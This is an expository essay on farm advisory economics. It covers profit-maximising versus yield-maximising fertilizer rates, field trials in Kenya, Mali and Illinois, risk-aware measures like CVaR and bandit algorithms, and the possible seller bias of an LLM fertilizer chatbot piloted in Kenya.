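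The strongest argument is that higher yields help people who are not the adviser's clients. When many farmers harvest more, food gets cheaper, which helps poor people in towns and the many smallholders who buy more grain than they sell. *Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender, estimated that high-yielding varieties raised food-crop yields in the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have reduced income per person there by 17% in 2010. No single farmer lowers the price of rice by growing more of it, so an adviser who looked only at each client's profit would ignore this benefit.

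Governments have a duty to consumers as well as farmers. A minister who fears a famine or an unaffordable bill for imported wheat has a legitimate reason to want more grain. J-PAL acknowledges this in the case of Kenya's agriculture ministry, whose fertilizer recommendations aimed at yields and exceeded the most profitable rate for farmers.

But a public goal is a poor reason to tell a farmer that something is good for her when it isn't. If the country needs more maize than she can profitably grow, the government can subsidise her fertilizer or guarantee a price. Then the extra yield is in her interest too, and the adviser can truthfully say so. If the government does neither, an adviser who still recommends the extra yield is asking a poor household to pay for cheaper food in the city.

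### The critics

The mildest criticism came from within agricultural research. In the 1970s a movement called farming systems research began to study the whole farm, including its labour, cash and other crops, before deciding what to test. Alvarez defined a good recommendation as the choice a farmer would make if she knew everything the scientists knew. This definition uses the scientists' knowledge to serve the farmer's goal instead of theirs. It also changes the form of the advice, giving the farmer odds to weigh against what she stands to lose. Two researchers in Rwanda, for instance, calculated that farmers who sowed beans at 90 kg per hectare instead of the usual 40 had a 69% chance of beating the profit they could normally expect.

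Robert Chambers went further in *Farmer First* (1989), which he edited with Arnold Pacey and Lori Ann Thrupp. He argued that sending finished technology from the research station to the village had worked on uniform, irrigated land but not in the complex and risky conditions most poor farmers faced. He wanted farmers to set the priorities and do much of the analysis and testing, with outsiders supporting them. Extension would offer farmers a range of options to choose from and adapt instead of a single package. By that standard, better messages would not have fixed Training and Visit, because they would still have passed from researchers down to farmers.

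In *Indigenous Agricultural Revolution* (1985), Paul Richards argued that West African farmers had long been inventing and testing methods suited to their own conditions, including crop mixtures that colonial agronomists had dismissed as untidy. Rice farmers he knew in Sierra Leone tried unfamiliar seed on small patches and compared how much they had sown with how much they harvested. They were measuring yield per basket of seed rather than per hectare, which makes sense for a household that has plenty of land but is tempted to eat its seed before the rains.

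James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) offers a more general explanation of why officials prefer simple measures. Scott argued that a government can manage only what it can see from the capital, so it simplifies things until they can be counted, and may then remake the world to match. In his first example, German foresters who counted timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce. The first generation of trees did well, but the next did much worse, after the benefits of the old forest soil had run out. Villagers also lost fodder, medicines and firewood, which the foresters had not counted. Scott saw the same narrowness in agronomists who judge a crop by its yield, when a farmer may also care about the straw, the taste and how well the grain keeps. He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes ignore, a skill that comes from long experience in one place.

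Critics often reply that these writers romanticise local practice. Books about farmers' ingenuity naturally describe the experiments that worked, but some local methods are bad, as the seaweed farmers' pod sizes were. Farmers also willingly drop old methods when they see something better. The World Bank's evaluators found little to praise in Kenya, but they credited extension with one notable success, the spread of hybrid maize in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

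A village also has no single body of knowledge that everyone shares. Ian Scoones and John Thompson sympathised with Chambers but argued in *Beyond Farmer First* (1994) that his approach paid too little attention to power and to differences between people in the same community. In a study in Mali that supports their argument, women were more likely than men to miss out on information from trained farmers in their villages, even though they had as much direct contact with those farmers on average.

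Scott accepted that some local skills deserve to disappear, such as lighting a fire with flint once people have matches, but he argued that officials usually can't tell from a distance which skills those are. That seems right, even if farmers are sometimes wrong. It took trials and a calculation of profits to find out that the seaweed farmers were wrong about pod size but right about spacing.

### Advisers who sell

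Anderson and Feder report that some public officers spent time promoting inputs on which they earned a commission, since nobody held them to account for the quality of their advice. Pethe calls input dealers "far from neutral", but an incentive to sell does not show what dealers actually recommend.

In *Does it matter who advises farmers?* (2021), David Wuepper, Nikolaus Roleff and Robert Finger compared Swiss fruit growers who faced the same invasive fruit fly. Growers advised by public extension were more likely to use preventive measures, while those advised privately were more likely to spray synthetic insecticides. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the growers and thought it unlikely that a hidden one explained the result, but the advisers were not randomly assigned. The findings also may not apply to advice given in a shop in rural Kenya, where conditions are very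 different.

A randomised trial in India shows that the sales motive can work in farmers' favour. Researchers gave seed dealers information about a flood-tolerant rice variety and kits for trying it out, and adoption among farmers rose by 56%. According to J-PAL, this was at least partly because dealers told their customers about the variety, expecting to sell more. Higher adoption doesn't necessarily mean higher profits, but the variety plausibly benefits farmers in flood-prone areas.

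The two results are compatible. A seller gains by recommending more of the product. That advice helps farmers who use too little and hurts those who already use too much. In Bangladesh, researchers gave rice farmers a chart for judging when the crop needed urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, by the colour of a leaf. A dealer who makes money on every bag of urea has little reason to hand out a chart that might lead customers to wait before applying it.

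AI advisers are now entering the same shops. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot in Kenya, running from February 2026 to January 2027, in which farmers can ask a WhatsApp chatbot which fertilizer to use, how much and when. One partner is OCP Kenya, part of a Moroccan group that makes phosphate fertilizer. The chatbot also sends notifications and summaries of activity to "agripreneurs", local agents who deliver inputs, give advice and help farmers sell their crops. This could help agents have inputs in stock at planting time, but they could also treat a farmer's question about yellow leaves as a sales lead.

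The pilot has no results yet, so any bias in this chatbot is only suspected. The researchers have randomly assigned some agents to work with the chatbot and others to carry on as before. A later, larger trial is to include a group that gets the advice without the coordination with agents, which could help show whether the link to a supplier changes what farmers buy. Higher fertilizer sales would not prove bias, because many Kenyan farmers may be using too little. A better test would compare the chatbot's recommended rates with those of an independent agronomist who had the same soil results and prices, and check whether the chatbot's errors mostly favour the seller.

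Farmers could avoid the conflict by paying for advice themselves. Anderson and Feder see advantages in this, because farmers who hire an adviser decide what the advice is about and can stop paying if it is bad. But poorer farmers would buy less advice. Even the Nigerian farmers who had already tried tailored advice would not pay its full cost. An AI adviser for smallholders will therefore usually depend on funding from a government, a donor or a company, which will want its own evidence that the money was well spent.

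## When more yield means less profit

Funders often accept larger harvests as evidence that advice works. For fertilizer, this standard rewards advice to apply too much, because the rate that produces the most grain is higher than the rate that earns the farmer the most money.

### Two peaks on one curve

The first few kilograms of nitrogen on a poor soil usually add a lot of grain. Later kilograms add less, and at some point another kilogram adds nothing. Agronomists call this relationship a response curve. Let x be the kilograms of nitrogen a farmer applies to a hectare, and f(x) the extra grain she harvests compared with using none. The slope of the curve, f′(x), is the extra grain from one more kilogram. Yield peaks where the slope reaches zero:

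f′(x) = 0

Now suppose a kilogram of grain is worth p and a kilogram of nitrogen costs w. If nitrogen is the only cost that changes, the farmer's profit from fertilizing is p·f(x) − w·x. Another kilogram is worth buying as long as the grain it adds is worth more than w, so profit peaks where the two are equal:

p·f′(x) = w

Unless the nitrogen is free, f′(x) is still above zero at this point. The farmer should stop while the crop is still responding.

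Take an invented field where f(x) = 30x − 0.15x², grain is worth $0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $3 a kilogram.

| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Extra grain (kg) | Value of grain | Cost of nitrogen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 656 | $131 | $75 | $56 |
| 50 | 1,125 | $225 | $150 | $75 |
| 75 | 1,406 | $281 | $225 | $56 |
| 100 | 1,500 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

The slope here is 30 − 0.3x. At 50 kg, one more kilogram of nitrogen adds 15 kg of grain, worth exactly $3. At 100 kg, another kilogram adds nothing. An adviser aiming for maximum yield would recommend 100 kg and could truthfully report 1,500 kg more grain per hectare, but the farmer would earn just as much with no fertilizer.

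The damage depends heavily on prices. If nitrogen cost $1, the most profitable rate would be 83 kg, and applying 100 kg would reduce the farmer's $208 profit by only about $8. If it cost $6 or more, she should buy none. An optimiser that scored only yield would recommend 100 kg in every case.

### What advisers learned in 1976

Economists were teaching this to agronomists half a century ago. In *From Agronomic Data to Farmer Recommendations*, a training manual for CIMMYT, Perrin, Winkelmann and colleagues (1976) defined a good recommendation much as Alvarez did, as the choice a fully informed farmer would make. They told agronomists to compare treatments by net benefit, the value of the crop minus every cost that changes with the decision, including the farmer's own time.

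The main example from Perrin and colleagues uses eight maize trials with twelve combinations of nitrogen and phosphate. The highest yield came from 150 kg of nitrogen and 50 kg of phosphate per hectare. The highest net benefit, $2,870, came from 100 kg of nitrogen and 50 kg of phosphate. (The dollars stand for no particular currency.) Perrin and colleagues instead recommended 50 kg of nitrogen and 25 kg of phosphate, which had a net benefit of $2,790 but cost $700 in fertilizer and labour, compared with $1,400 for the most profitable treatment and $1,800 for the highest-yielding one.

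They did so because small farmers are short of money to invest. Raising spending from $700 to $1,400 raised profit by only $80, a return of 11%, at a time when village moneylenders often charged around 100% a year. As a rule of thumb, they advised against any extra spending that returned less than 40% in a season, though they didn't claim that figure was very accurate. They also warned against judging extra spending by the average return, which was 63% on the full $1,400 only because the first $700 earned 114%.

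If r is the lowest return a farmer will accept, the profit condition becomes p·f′(x) = w(1 + r). With r at 40%, the best rate on the invented field falls from 50 to 30 kg. The farmer gives up $12 of profit but has $60 more cash until harvest.

The highest-yielding treatment in the manual would have earned a farmer $50 more than the recommended one, if she could spare another $1,100 and nothing went wrong. An adviser who aimed at yield would have done her little harm on average, except by tying up so much of her money for so small a gain.

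### Fertilizer trials in western Kenya

In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested an official recommendation on ordinary farms. Kenya's agriculture ministry advised maize growers to use hybrid seed and fertilizer, a combination that had raised yields by 40% to 100% on experimental farms. In Busia, a fairly poor district, only 24% of the farmers in the sample had used fertilizer in the previous year. The rest may have been missing an opportunity, or the package may not have been profitable on farms like theirs.

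The researchers ran trials in six growing seasons, starting in July 2000. They chose farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools, and a field officer measured three adjacent plots of 30 square metres on each farm. In the early trials, one randomly chosen plot received nitrogen fertilizer when the maize was knee-high. Another received the ministry's full package of hybrid seed and fertilizer at both planting and knee height. The farmer planted the third with traditional seed and no fertilizer. Several trials also compared a quarter, a half and a whole teaspoon of the knee-height fertilizer per planting hole. A Dutch NGO paid for the inputs, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the harvests.

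| Treatment | Yield gain, mean (median) | Return over the season, mean (median) | Standard error of mean return | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 28% (9%) | 4.8% (−27.7%) | 38.8 | 112 |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% (24%) | 36.0% (23.9%) | 16.9 | 202 |
| 1 teaspoon | 63% (31%) | −10.8% (−16.9%) | 8.4 | 274 |
| Full official package | 91% (49%) | −38.9% (−49.4%) | 10.4 | 85 |

The return is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a percentage of that cost. It leaves out family labour, because farmers reported spending no more time weeding the fertilized plots.

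The ministry's package nearly doubled the harvest, but a farmer who paid for it would on average have got back only 61 shillings' worth of extra maize for every 100 she spent. Half a teaspoon was much more profitable. The researchers estimated that using it on an average maize field would add about 1,100 shillings to a family's income, more than a month's farm wages.

The response curve helps explain the pattern. Suppose half a teaspoon per hole costs a farmer 100 shillings. On these averages, it brings in extra maize worth 136 shillings. A whole teaspoon costs 200 shillings and brings in 178, so the second half-teaspoon adds only 42 shillings' worth of maize. The calculation is rough because the averages come partly from different farms and seasons.

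The return on a quarter of a teaspoon has such a large standard error that we can learn almost nothing from it. The loss on a whole teaspoon could also be due to chance, but the loss on the full package almost certainly isn't. The medians are lower than the means throughout, which suggests that some very good results pulled the means up. More than half of the quarter-teaspoon results were losses.

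The plots were also tiny, so a few missing plants could noticeably change a result. Plants at the edge of a plot tend to grow better because they have more light and space, so Perrin and colleagues suggested reducing yields from small plots by 20%. If the same correction applied in Busia, the average return on half a teaspoon would fall from 36% to about 9%.

The price of maize matters as much. Duflo and colleagues used the price just before the next harvest, when maize is scarce, because most of these families were buying it by then. A family that sold straight after harvest would earn less, and a price just over a quarter lower would wipe out the average gain from half a teaspoon. Both problems weaken the case that half a teaspoon is profitable and add to the case against the official package, which lost money even on generous assumptions. The package might still be profitable for farmers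 who can provide other inputs that the crop needs.

### Free fertilizer in Mali

Field staff worked closely with the Kenyan farmers. Beaman, Karlan and colleagues (2013), in *Profitability of Fertilizer*, instead gave fertilizer away and let farmers decide how to use it. In 2010 they randomly assigned 383 women rice farmers in southern Mali to three groups. They gave 135 women the full recommended quantity for their plots, 123 half, and 125 none. The women who received fertilizer also got a half-hour explanation, but no further training or supervision.

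The value of the harvest rose by 17% with the half grant and 31% with the full one. J-PAL's *The Profitability of Fertilizer in Mali* puts these gains at about $12 and $22, compared with an average harvest worth $73 in the group that received nothing. The researchers calculated profit by subtracting the women's expenses, counting the fertilizer as if they had bought it but leaving out family labour. They found no evidence that profit rose with either grant, whether or not they also subtracted a wage for family labour.

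One reason is that the women who received fertilizer also spent more on herbicide and hired workers. This is sensible with a bigger crop, but a simple response curve assumes that such costs stay the same. When the researchers subtracted only the cost of fertilizer, the full grant appeared to raise profit by about $6, though this could easily have been chance. An AI adviser that counted fertilizer as the only cost would overestimate profit in the same way.

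The experiment doesn't show that fertilizer was unprofitable. The 90% confidence interval for the return on the extra inputs runs from −48% to +46%, which includes the best average return in Kenya. The estimate also uses harvest-time rice prices, so a family that stored its rice until prices rose might have done better.

This uncertainty is a problem for farmers as well as researchers. Profits varied so much that even the largest plausible gain from the full grant was about a fifth of a standard deviation. A woman who tried a little fertilizer on her own plot might harvest more rice but have no way to tell whether the fertilizer had paid for itself.

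### Past the profitable rate in richer countries

Large commercial farms also spend more on inputs than is most profitable. *Farmers' Spending on Variable Inputs Tends to Maximise Crop Yields, Not Profit* (Reader, Revoredo-Giha and colleagues) analysed over 10,300 wheat and oilseed rape crops grown in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013. It compared each farm's spending with that farm's own average, so differences in soil or skill between farms would not distort the results. An extra £1 spent on fertilizer for wheat raised the value of the crop by only about 18p. Extra spending still raised yields very slightly, so farmers were close to the highest yield but well past the highest profit.

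Fertilizer was clearly profitable overall, and the losses came from the last part of the spending. The survey recorded spending rather than quantities, so a farmer who paid a high price could look like one who used too much. Reader and colleagues suggest possible causes including optimism, fear of a poor crop, and advisers who are trained in agronomy or earn money from sales. They had little evidence about the advice itself. They also cite Chinese trials suggesting that maize growers could earn more by cutting nitrogen by 30%, from an average of 224 kg per hectare.

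After an influential paper in 1973, the official advice from many state universities in the United States was to multiply the expected maize yield by a fixed amount of nitrogen, such as 1.2 pounds per bushel, and adjust for the previous crop. This rule ignores prices. *The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations* (Nafziger, Sawyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that it was also a poor guide to what the crop needed. In a ten-year study in Illinois, maize on fertile prairie soils yielded 197 bushels an acre with 133 pounds of nitrogen, while maize in the south of the state yielded 144 bushels with 155 pounds. The rule would have recommended about 65 pounds too much on the prairie soils.

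Fertile soil supplies a lot of nitrogen, especially in weather that also suits maize. Thorburn, Biggs and Puntel (2024) conclude in *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum* that even an accurate yield forecast would be of little use in deciding how much nitrogen fertilizer to apply. An AI adviser that predicts yield very well would therefore still need information on how the crop responds to nitrogen.

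According to Iowa State University Extension's *Concepts and Rationale for Regional Nitrogen Rate Guidelines for Corn* (2006), agronomists from the Corn Belt, the main US maize region, began discussing their different methods for setting nitrogen rates in 2004. The approach that followed, maximum return to nitrogen, is now used in seven states. Researchers fit a response curve to each of many field trials. For every possible rate, they multiply the extra maize by its price, subtract the cost of the nitrogen, and average the results across the trials. They recommend the rate with the highest average, which applies the profit condition to a whole region.

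The recommended nitrogen rate depends on prices. With maize at $5 a bushel in central Illinois, the rate falls from 181 to 141 pounds an acre when the price of nitrogen rises from $0.50 to $1.25 a pound. At the higher price, a farmer who still applied 181 pounds would spend $50 more an acre to gain $33 worth of maize.

Farmers had good reason to use the calculator in 2026, when the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up fertilizer prices. In *High Fertilizer Prices Suggest Reconsidering Application Rates*, Paulson, Schnitkey and colleagues (2026) found that the most profitable rate for maize after soybeans in central Illinois had fallen from 178 to 172 pounds since the previous autumn. Many farmers were applying 25 to 50 pounds too much, at a cost of $15 to $30 an acre. Vilhauer (2026) reported in *Fertilizer costs add pressure to farmers' 2027 production budgets*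 that fertilizer was still straining budgets in November.

Farm records show a similar pattern. Precision Conservation Management's *The Business Case for Conservation* (2026) groups maize fields on productive Illinois soils from 2015 to 2025 by how much nitrogen they received. Return here means the money left to pay for the land and the farmer's own work. Fields that received more than 225 pounds of nitrogen an acre had the highest average yield, 234 bushels an acre, but the lowest average return, $328 an acre. The highest average return, $354, came from fields that received 151 to 175 pounds and yielded 223 bushels.

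The comparison is not an experiment, and Precision Conservation Management's *Farmers Who Applied Less Nitrogen Made $65 More Per Acre in 2025* acknowledges that some farmers try to keep all their costs down while others try to maximise production. Some of the difference in returns may therefore come from savings on things other than nitrogen. Less nitrogen was also not always more profitable, since fields that received under 150 pounds earned the least of any group in 2020 and 2024.

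The stakes per acre are fairly small in Illinois, because nitrogen is cheap relative to maize. At the prices Paulson and colleagues used for spring 2026, a kilogram of nitrogen cost the same as 7.6 kg of maize, about half the ratio on the invented field. Illinois Extension's *How MRTN works and the economics behind nitrogen rates* (2026) reports that the most profitable rate often yields only one or two bushels an acre less than the maximum. Missing the best rate by 12 to 14 pounds typically costs less than a dollar an acre.

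Some farmers who exceeded the official rate also turned out to be partly right. As newer trials replaced older ones, the recommendation for southern Illinois rose from 171 pounds in 2015 to 200 in 2021. A member of a project that runs trials on private farms in Iowa told AgriNews (2025), "Farmers knew optimum rates were increasing before we did."

A more basic criticism is that no fixed rate can suit every year. *Optimizing nitrogen management in corn production by location, management, and weather* (van Es and Marjerison, 2026) argues that rain can wash away so much nitrogen that the best rate on the same field varies widely between seasons. It recommends Adapt-N, a paid tool that simulates soil nitrogen from current weather. Van Es and Marjerison are not neutral, as Adapt-N came out of Cornell, where van Es is a professor, and Marjerison works for a digital agronomy company. But the average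 best rate in Iowa's trials did fall from 226 pounds in 2024 to 171 in 2025, according to Iowa Corn's *Stewardship Advocate* (2026). This variation is a reason to estimate the most profitable rate better, not to aim for yield. Iowa's own free tool, N-FACT, estimates both the most profitable rate and the highest-yielding one, so farmers can see the gap between them.

### Subsidies, food supply and pollution

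The amount of extra grain a fertilizer subsidy produces, and the cost of that grain, depend on the response curve. Suppose the government pays $1 towards each kilogram of nitrogen on the invented field. The farmer now pays $2, so her most profitable rate rises from 50 to 67 kg and she harvests another 208 kg of grain. The extra nitrogen costs the farmer and the government $50 between them, or 24 cents per kilogram of extra grain, compared with the market price of 20 cents. That could be a good bargain for a country facing a grain shortage.

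Aiming for the highest yield would still be a mistake. Even if grain were worth three times its market price to the country, the best rate would be 83 kg, not the 100 kg that gives the highest yield, because the last few kilograms of nitrogen add so little grain. The farmer herself would have a reason to use 100 kg only if the nitrogen were free.

A subsidy can also help farmers reach a fertilizer rate that is already in their interest. According to Duflo and colleagues, many governments cut fertilizer subsidies, partly because economists believed that farmers would buy fertilizer anyway if it was profitable. Critics blamed the cuts for large falls in production, and some governments brought the subsidies back. The critics' case is stronger where farmers intend to buy fertilizer but run out of cash first, as many in western Kenya said they did.

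Where farmers already use a lot of nitrogen, using less would usually be better for the public. Illinois Extension notes that nitrogen losses from fields rise much faster once farmers exceed the most profitable rate. Some of the lost nitrogen pollutes rivers and drinking water, at other people's expense. Reader and colleagues cite an estimate that the best rate for society on northern European cereals is at least 50 kg per hectare below the best rate for the farmer.

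An AI adviser can account for a subsidy by using the price the farmer pays. In the Malian study area, government subsidies covered roughly 33% to 43% of the cost of fertilizer, so an adviser that used the full price would have recommended too little. Somebody also has to update the price when the subsidy ends. On the invented field, a farmer who kept applying 67 kg at the full price would earn $67 a hectare from her fertilizer instead of $75.

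## Average yields and bad years

The fertilizer rate that earns the most on average can still leave a family short of food in a dry year. A household needs enough food every year, but the calculations behind such rates combine results from many fields and seasons.

*Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (Gautron, Baudry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two ways of growing maize. One yields 3,000 kg per hectare every year, and the other yields 5,000 kg in half of years and 1,000 kg in the rest. Both average 3,000 kg, so an adviser that scores only average yield would rate them equally, although most farmers would probably prefer the steady harvest.

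Suppose a family with one hectare eats 1,500 kg of maize a year. The steady harvest always leaves it 1,500 kg to sell, while the variable one leaves it 500 kg short in every bad year. It could store grain from good years, but the first year may be a bad one, and insects and damp spoil stored maize. Bad years also come in runs. If each year has a 50% chance of being bad, the chance of at least two bad years in a row within ten years is 86%.

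### Scoring a risky harvest

Economists usually handle this with expected utility. A utility function u gives each harvest y a value, and the curve gets flatter as harvests grow, because the first sacks of maize keep the family fed and later ones pay for less urgent things. The score of a plan is the average of these values, weighted by the probability p of each harvest:

EU = p₁u(y₁) + p₂u(y₂) + …

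If u(y) is the square root of y, the steady harvest scores 54.8 and the variable one 51.2. A steady harvest of 2,618 kg would also score 51.2, so this farmer would give up 382 kg a year on average to avoid the risk. A farmer whose utility follows the logarithm of y, which flattens faster, would give up 764 kg. Somebody has to choose the curve, though, and no farmer can be expected to know whether hers is a square root or a logarithm.

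Safety-first rules use a figure she is more likely to know, the harvest below which the family is in serious trouble. A. D. Roy's *Safety First and the Holding of Assets* (1952), a paper on investments, proposed choosing the option with the lowest chance of falling below such a level. Lester Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955) instead proposed setting a limit on that chance, such as 5%, and choosing the option with the highest average within that limit. With a disaster level of 1,500 kg, both rules favour the steady harvest.

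These rules don't account for how bad a disaster is, so a harvest of 1,400 kg counts the same as no harvest. They can also favour a gamble. If the family needed 4,000 kg, the steady harvest would fall short every year and the variable one only half the time, so Roy's rule would favour the variable one.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures how bad the bad years are. It is the average outcome in the worst share of years, and that share is written α. Here are ten equally likely harvests under two invented plans, in kilograms per hectare, sorted from worst to best:

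| Plan | Harvests | Average | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, 800, 2,000, 2,800, 3,200, 3,600, 4,000, 4,400, 4,800, 5,000 | 3,100 | 600 |
| B | 1,500, 1,900, 2,300, 2,600, 2,900, 3,100, 3,300, 3,500, 3,800, 4,100 | 2,900 | 1,700 |

The worst 20% of ten years is two years, so the CVaR of plan A is (400 + 800) / 2 = 600 kg, and that of plan B is (1,500 + 1,900) / 2 = 1,700 kg. Plan A's average yield over all ten years is 200 kg higher than plan B's, but its average over the worst two years is 1,100 kg lower. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. At 80%, the two plans have almost the same CVaR, so only a farmer who worries very little about bad years would choose plan A.

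A more general formula also works when the worst share is not a whole number of years:

CVaR = the largest value, over all x, of x − (average shortfall below x) / α

For plan A with α at 20%, 800 is one x that gives the largest value. Only one harvest falls short of it, by 400 kg, so the average shortfall over ten years is 40 kg. The result is again 600, from 800 − 40 / 0.2.

Ten years of records contain only two harvests from the worst 20%, so one unusual drought can change the CVaR estimate a great deal. The CVaR of yield is also still a proxy for the farmer's goals. When drought hits a whole district, maize prices rise, and a family that has to buy food must pay more for it after a smaller harvest.

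### When to plant maize

Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, applied CVaR to planting dates. With DSSAT, a widely used crop simulator, they modelled maize grown without irrigation on shallow, sandy soil. For each of four planting dates, 15 days apart, they simulated a million seasons of random weather based on historical records. The yields below are in kilograms per hectare.

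| Planting day | Worst 5% | Worst 20% | Worst 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 448 | 2,238 | 3,016 |
| 72 | 46 | 627 | 2,570 | 3,273 |
| 87 | 287 | 1,059 | 3,074 | 3,629 |
| 102 | 538 | 1,515 | 3,120 | 3,586 |

Day 87 has the highest average yield, 43 kg more than day 102. Day 102 yields 456 kg more in the worst fifth of years, while day 87 yields about 168 kg more in the rest. An optimiser built to maximise average yield would choose day 87, but a family that depends on its own maize would almost certainly be better off with day 102.

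A real adviser, without a million seasons to consult, would have to learn which planting date is best while farmers were following its advice. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and any coin spent testing a poor machine can't be played on the best one.

The algorithm that Baudry and colleagues propose works like this:

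1. Before the first season, it gives each planting date one invented result, the highest yield that could possibly occur, which they set at 10 tonnes per hectare.
2. Each season, it assigns random weights to the past results for each date and calculates the CVaR of the weighted results.
3. It recommends the date with the highest score.
4. It adds the actual harvest to that date's record, and the process repeats.

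When a date has only a few results, the random weights make its score vary widely, so its score is sometimes the highest and the date gets another trial. As results accumulate, the score settles close to the true CVaR. Baudry and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no algorithm that performs reliably across such problems can learn with smaller losses.

Over 10,000 simulated seasons, with α at 20%, the algorithm's choices fell short of the best date by an average of about 20 kg per hectare per season, measured by CVaR. Two older algorithms fell short by about 102 and 487 kg. No farmer has 10,000 seasons to learn from. A service could collect results from thousands of farms at once, but the algorithm would then need to make many recommendations before any harvest results came in.

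### Fertilizer for 500 simulated farmers

Gautron and colleagues adapted the method for groups of farmers. They simulated 500 maize growers around Koutiala in southern Mali, on seven types of soil. Each year between 250 and 350 of them volunteered to try one of ten nitrogen plans. The algorithm learned from their harvests, separately for each soil type, and used the results to choose the next year's recommendations.

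The score was not yield but "yield excess". If Y is the yield with fertilizer, Y₀ the yield without it, and N the kilograms of nitrogen, then:

yield excess = Y − Y₀ − 15N

The score subtracts 15 kg of maize for each kilogram of nitrogen used, so a plan that used 70 kg of nitrogen to produce 2,000 kg of extra maize would score 950 kg. Fifteen kilograms is the average amount of extra grain that farmers in sub-Saharan Africa get from a kilogram of nitrogen. The subtraction has much the same effect as charging for fertilizer, but Gautron and colleagues left out actual prices because they change from year to year.

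The bandit algorithm was compared with a simpler trial, in which farmers test all ten plans equally for three or five years and then all switch to the one that did best. After four years, the average yield excess in the worst 30% of results was 318 kg per hectare with the algorithm, 168 kg with the three-year trial and 74 kg with the five-year trial. The year-four comparison particularly disadvantages the five-year trial, because its farmers were still testing poor plans. But the algorithm stayed ahead for all 20 simulated years.

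It also spread the risk of experimenting among the farmers by giving the most promising plans first to those with the worst results so far. In an ordinary trial, a farmer can by chance get a bad plan several years in a row.

The algorithm's advantage depended on giving extra weight to bad years. When Gautron and colleagues scored the methods by plain averages, the three-year trial did best. The algorithm also learned slowly. On one of the most common soils, it had recommended the best plan only about half the time over 20 years, compared with 31% for the five-year trial.

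Both studies are simulations, and the Malian one makes the problem easier than it is in reality. Its simulated farmers followed the advice closely, pests never attacked their crops, and each farm's weather was independent of the others'. Real droughts hit most of a district at once, so 300 harvests from one year provide much less information about bad years than 300 harvests from different years. An algorithm that learned from five good seasons could be very confident in its advice and still be quite wrong about bad years.

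Neither algorithm appears to have a published field test. Later work has improved the methods. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) builds agronomists' response curves into bandit algorithms so they learn from fewer trials. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) evaluates recommendation methods on trial data for 16 nitrogen programmes.

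*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) reports trials of machine-learning fertilizer advice at five wheat sites in the 2024–25 season. The system recommended 197 kg of nitrogen per hectare instead of the usual 320 kg, a large saving on fertilizer, and yields did not differ significantly at any site. Protein was lower at all five, though only one site reached the 13% that milling wheat needs, and it did so at both rates. One season of trials can't show how the lower rate would affect the crop in a year with unusual weather.

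### Farmers who lost from a good average

An average yield gain can hide losses on some farms as well as in some years. A project in Malawi promoted planting trees and shrubs that add nitrogen to the soil, either among maize or in rotation with it. *Loading the Dice in Favour of the Farmer* (Coe, Njoloma and Sinclair, 2016) compared maize plots with and without these plants on the same farms over two seasons. Average yields were higher with all five species, by 0.32 to 0.81 tonnes per hectare. But for the four species with enough data, between 18% and 33% of farmers harvested less maize on the plot with these plants.

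Some of these losses were predictable. For gliricidia, the species with the most data, Coe and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a loss under different conditions. It was 7% on a low-lying farm with many trees and no fertilizer on either plot. It was 78% on a high farm with few trees, where the farmer fertilized only the plot without trees. A farmer in the second situation who heard only about the average gain would have received bad advice, and she might have lost maize every year.

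The rest of the variation was unexplained, and Coe and colleagues argue that advisers have a duty to tell farmers about it. Their figures may understate the risk of trying the trees, because the study included only households that had kept them for four years. Farmers also chose which plots to plant with trees, so some of the differences may come from the soil. The trees may also have provided firewood and fodder, which the study didn't count.

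### How much harvest caution costs

*Is closing the agricultural yield gap a "risky" endeavor?* (Gatti, Cecil and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much of their maize harvest farmers in Zambia give up to avoid risk. They harvest one or two tonnes per hectare, out of a potential of around nine. The researchers used the crop model DSSAT to simulate different seeds and fertilizer rates under about 30 years of weather, then used prices to calculate the profits. They compared the most profitable choices with those of a slightly cautious farmer, who accepts a lower average profit if it varies less. Surveys of 749 farmers in 12 districts showed what people actually used and harvested.

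Caution accounted for 24% of the gap. Another 33% came from farmers getting less than they could from the inputs they had, and 32% from limited access to inputs. Only 10% came from the difference between the highest yield and the highest profit. A skilful farmer with enough inputs might still stop short of the maximum yield, either out of caution or because a lower yield is more profitable. An adviser that switched from maximising yield to maximising average profit would address only the second reason, which accounted for less of the gap.

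The 24% is the difference between two simulated harvests, so it does not show that Zambian farmers hold back for this reason. Gatti and colleagues consider it an underestimate because they assumed only slight caution. The simulator also leaves out pests, which could make expensive inputs even riskier.

Experiments in northern Ghana provide more direct evidence that risk changes what farmers do. Almost 70% of the households there said they had missed meals in the past year because they couldn't afford food. Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2013), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, randomly divided 502 maize-growing households into four groups. One received cash, one free rainfall insurance, one both, and one neither. The insurance paid out if a nearby rain gauge recorded too many wet or dry days.

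Insured farmers spent substantially more on their farms and cultivated more land. Cash alone increased spending on fertilizer and other chemicals but had little effect on total spending. If farmers had been underinvesting mainly because they lacked money, the cash should have raised their total spending, and the insurance, which gave them nothing in advance, should not have. Many farmers could evidently find the money but were unwilling to risk it without insurance.

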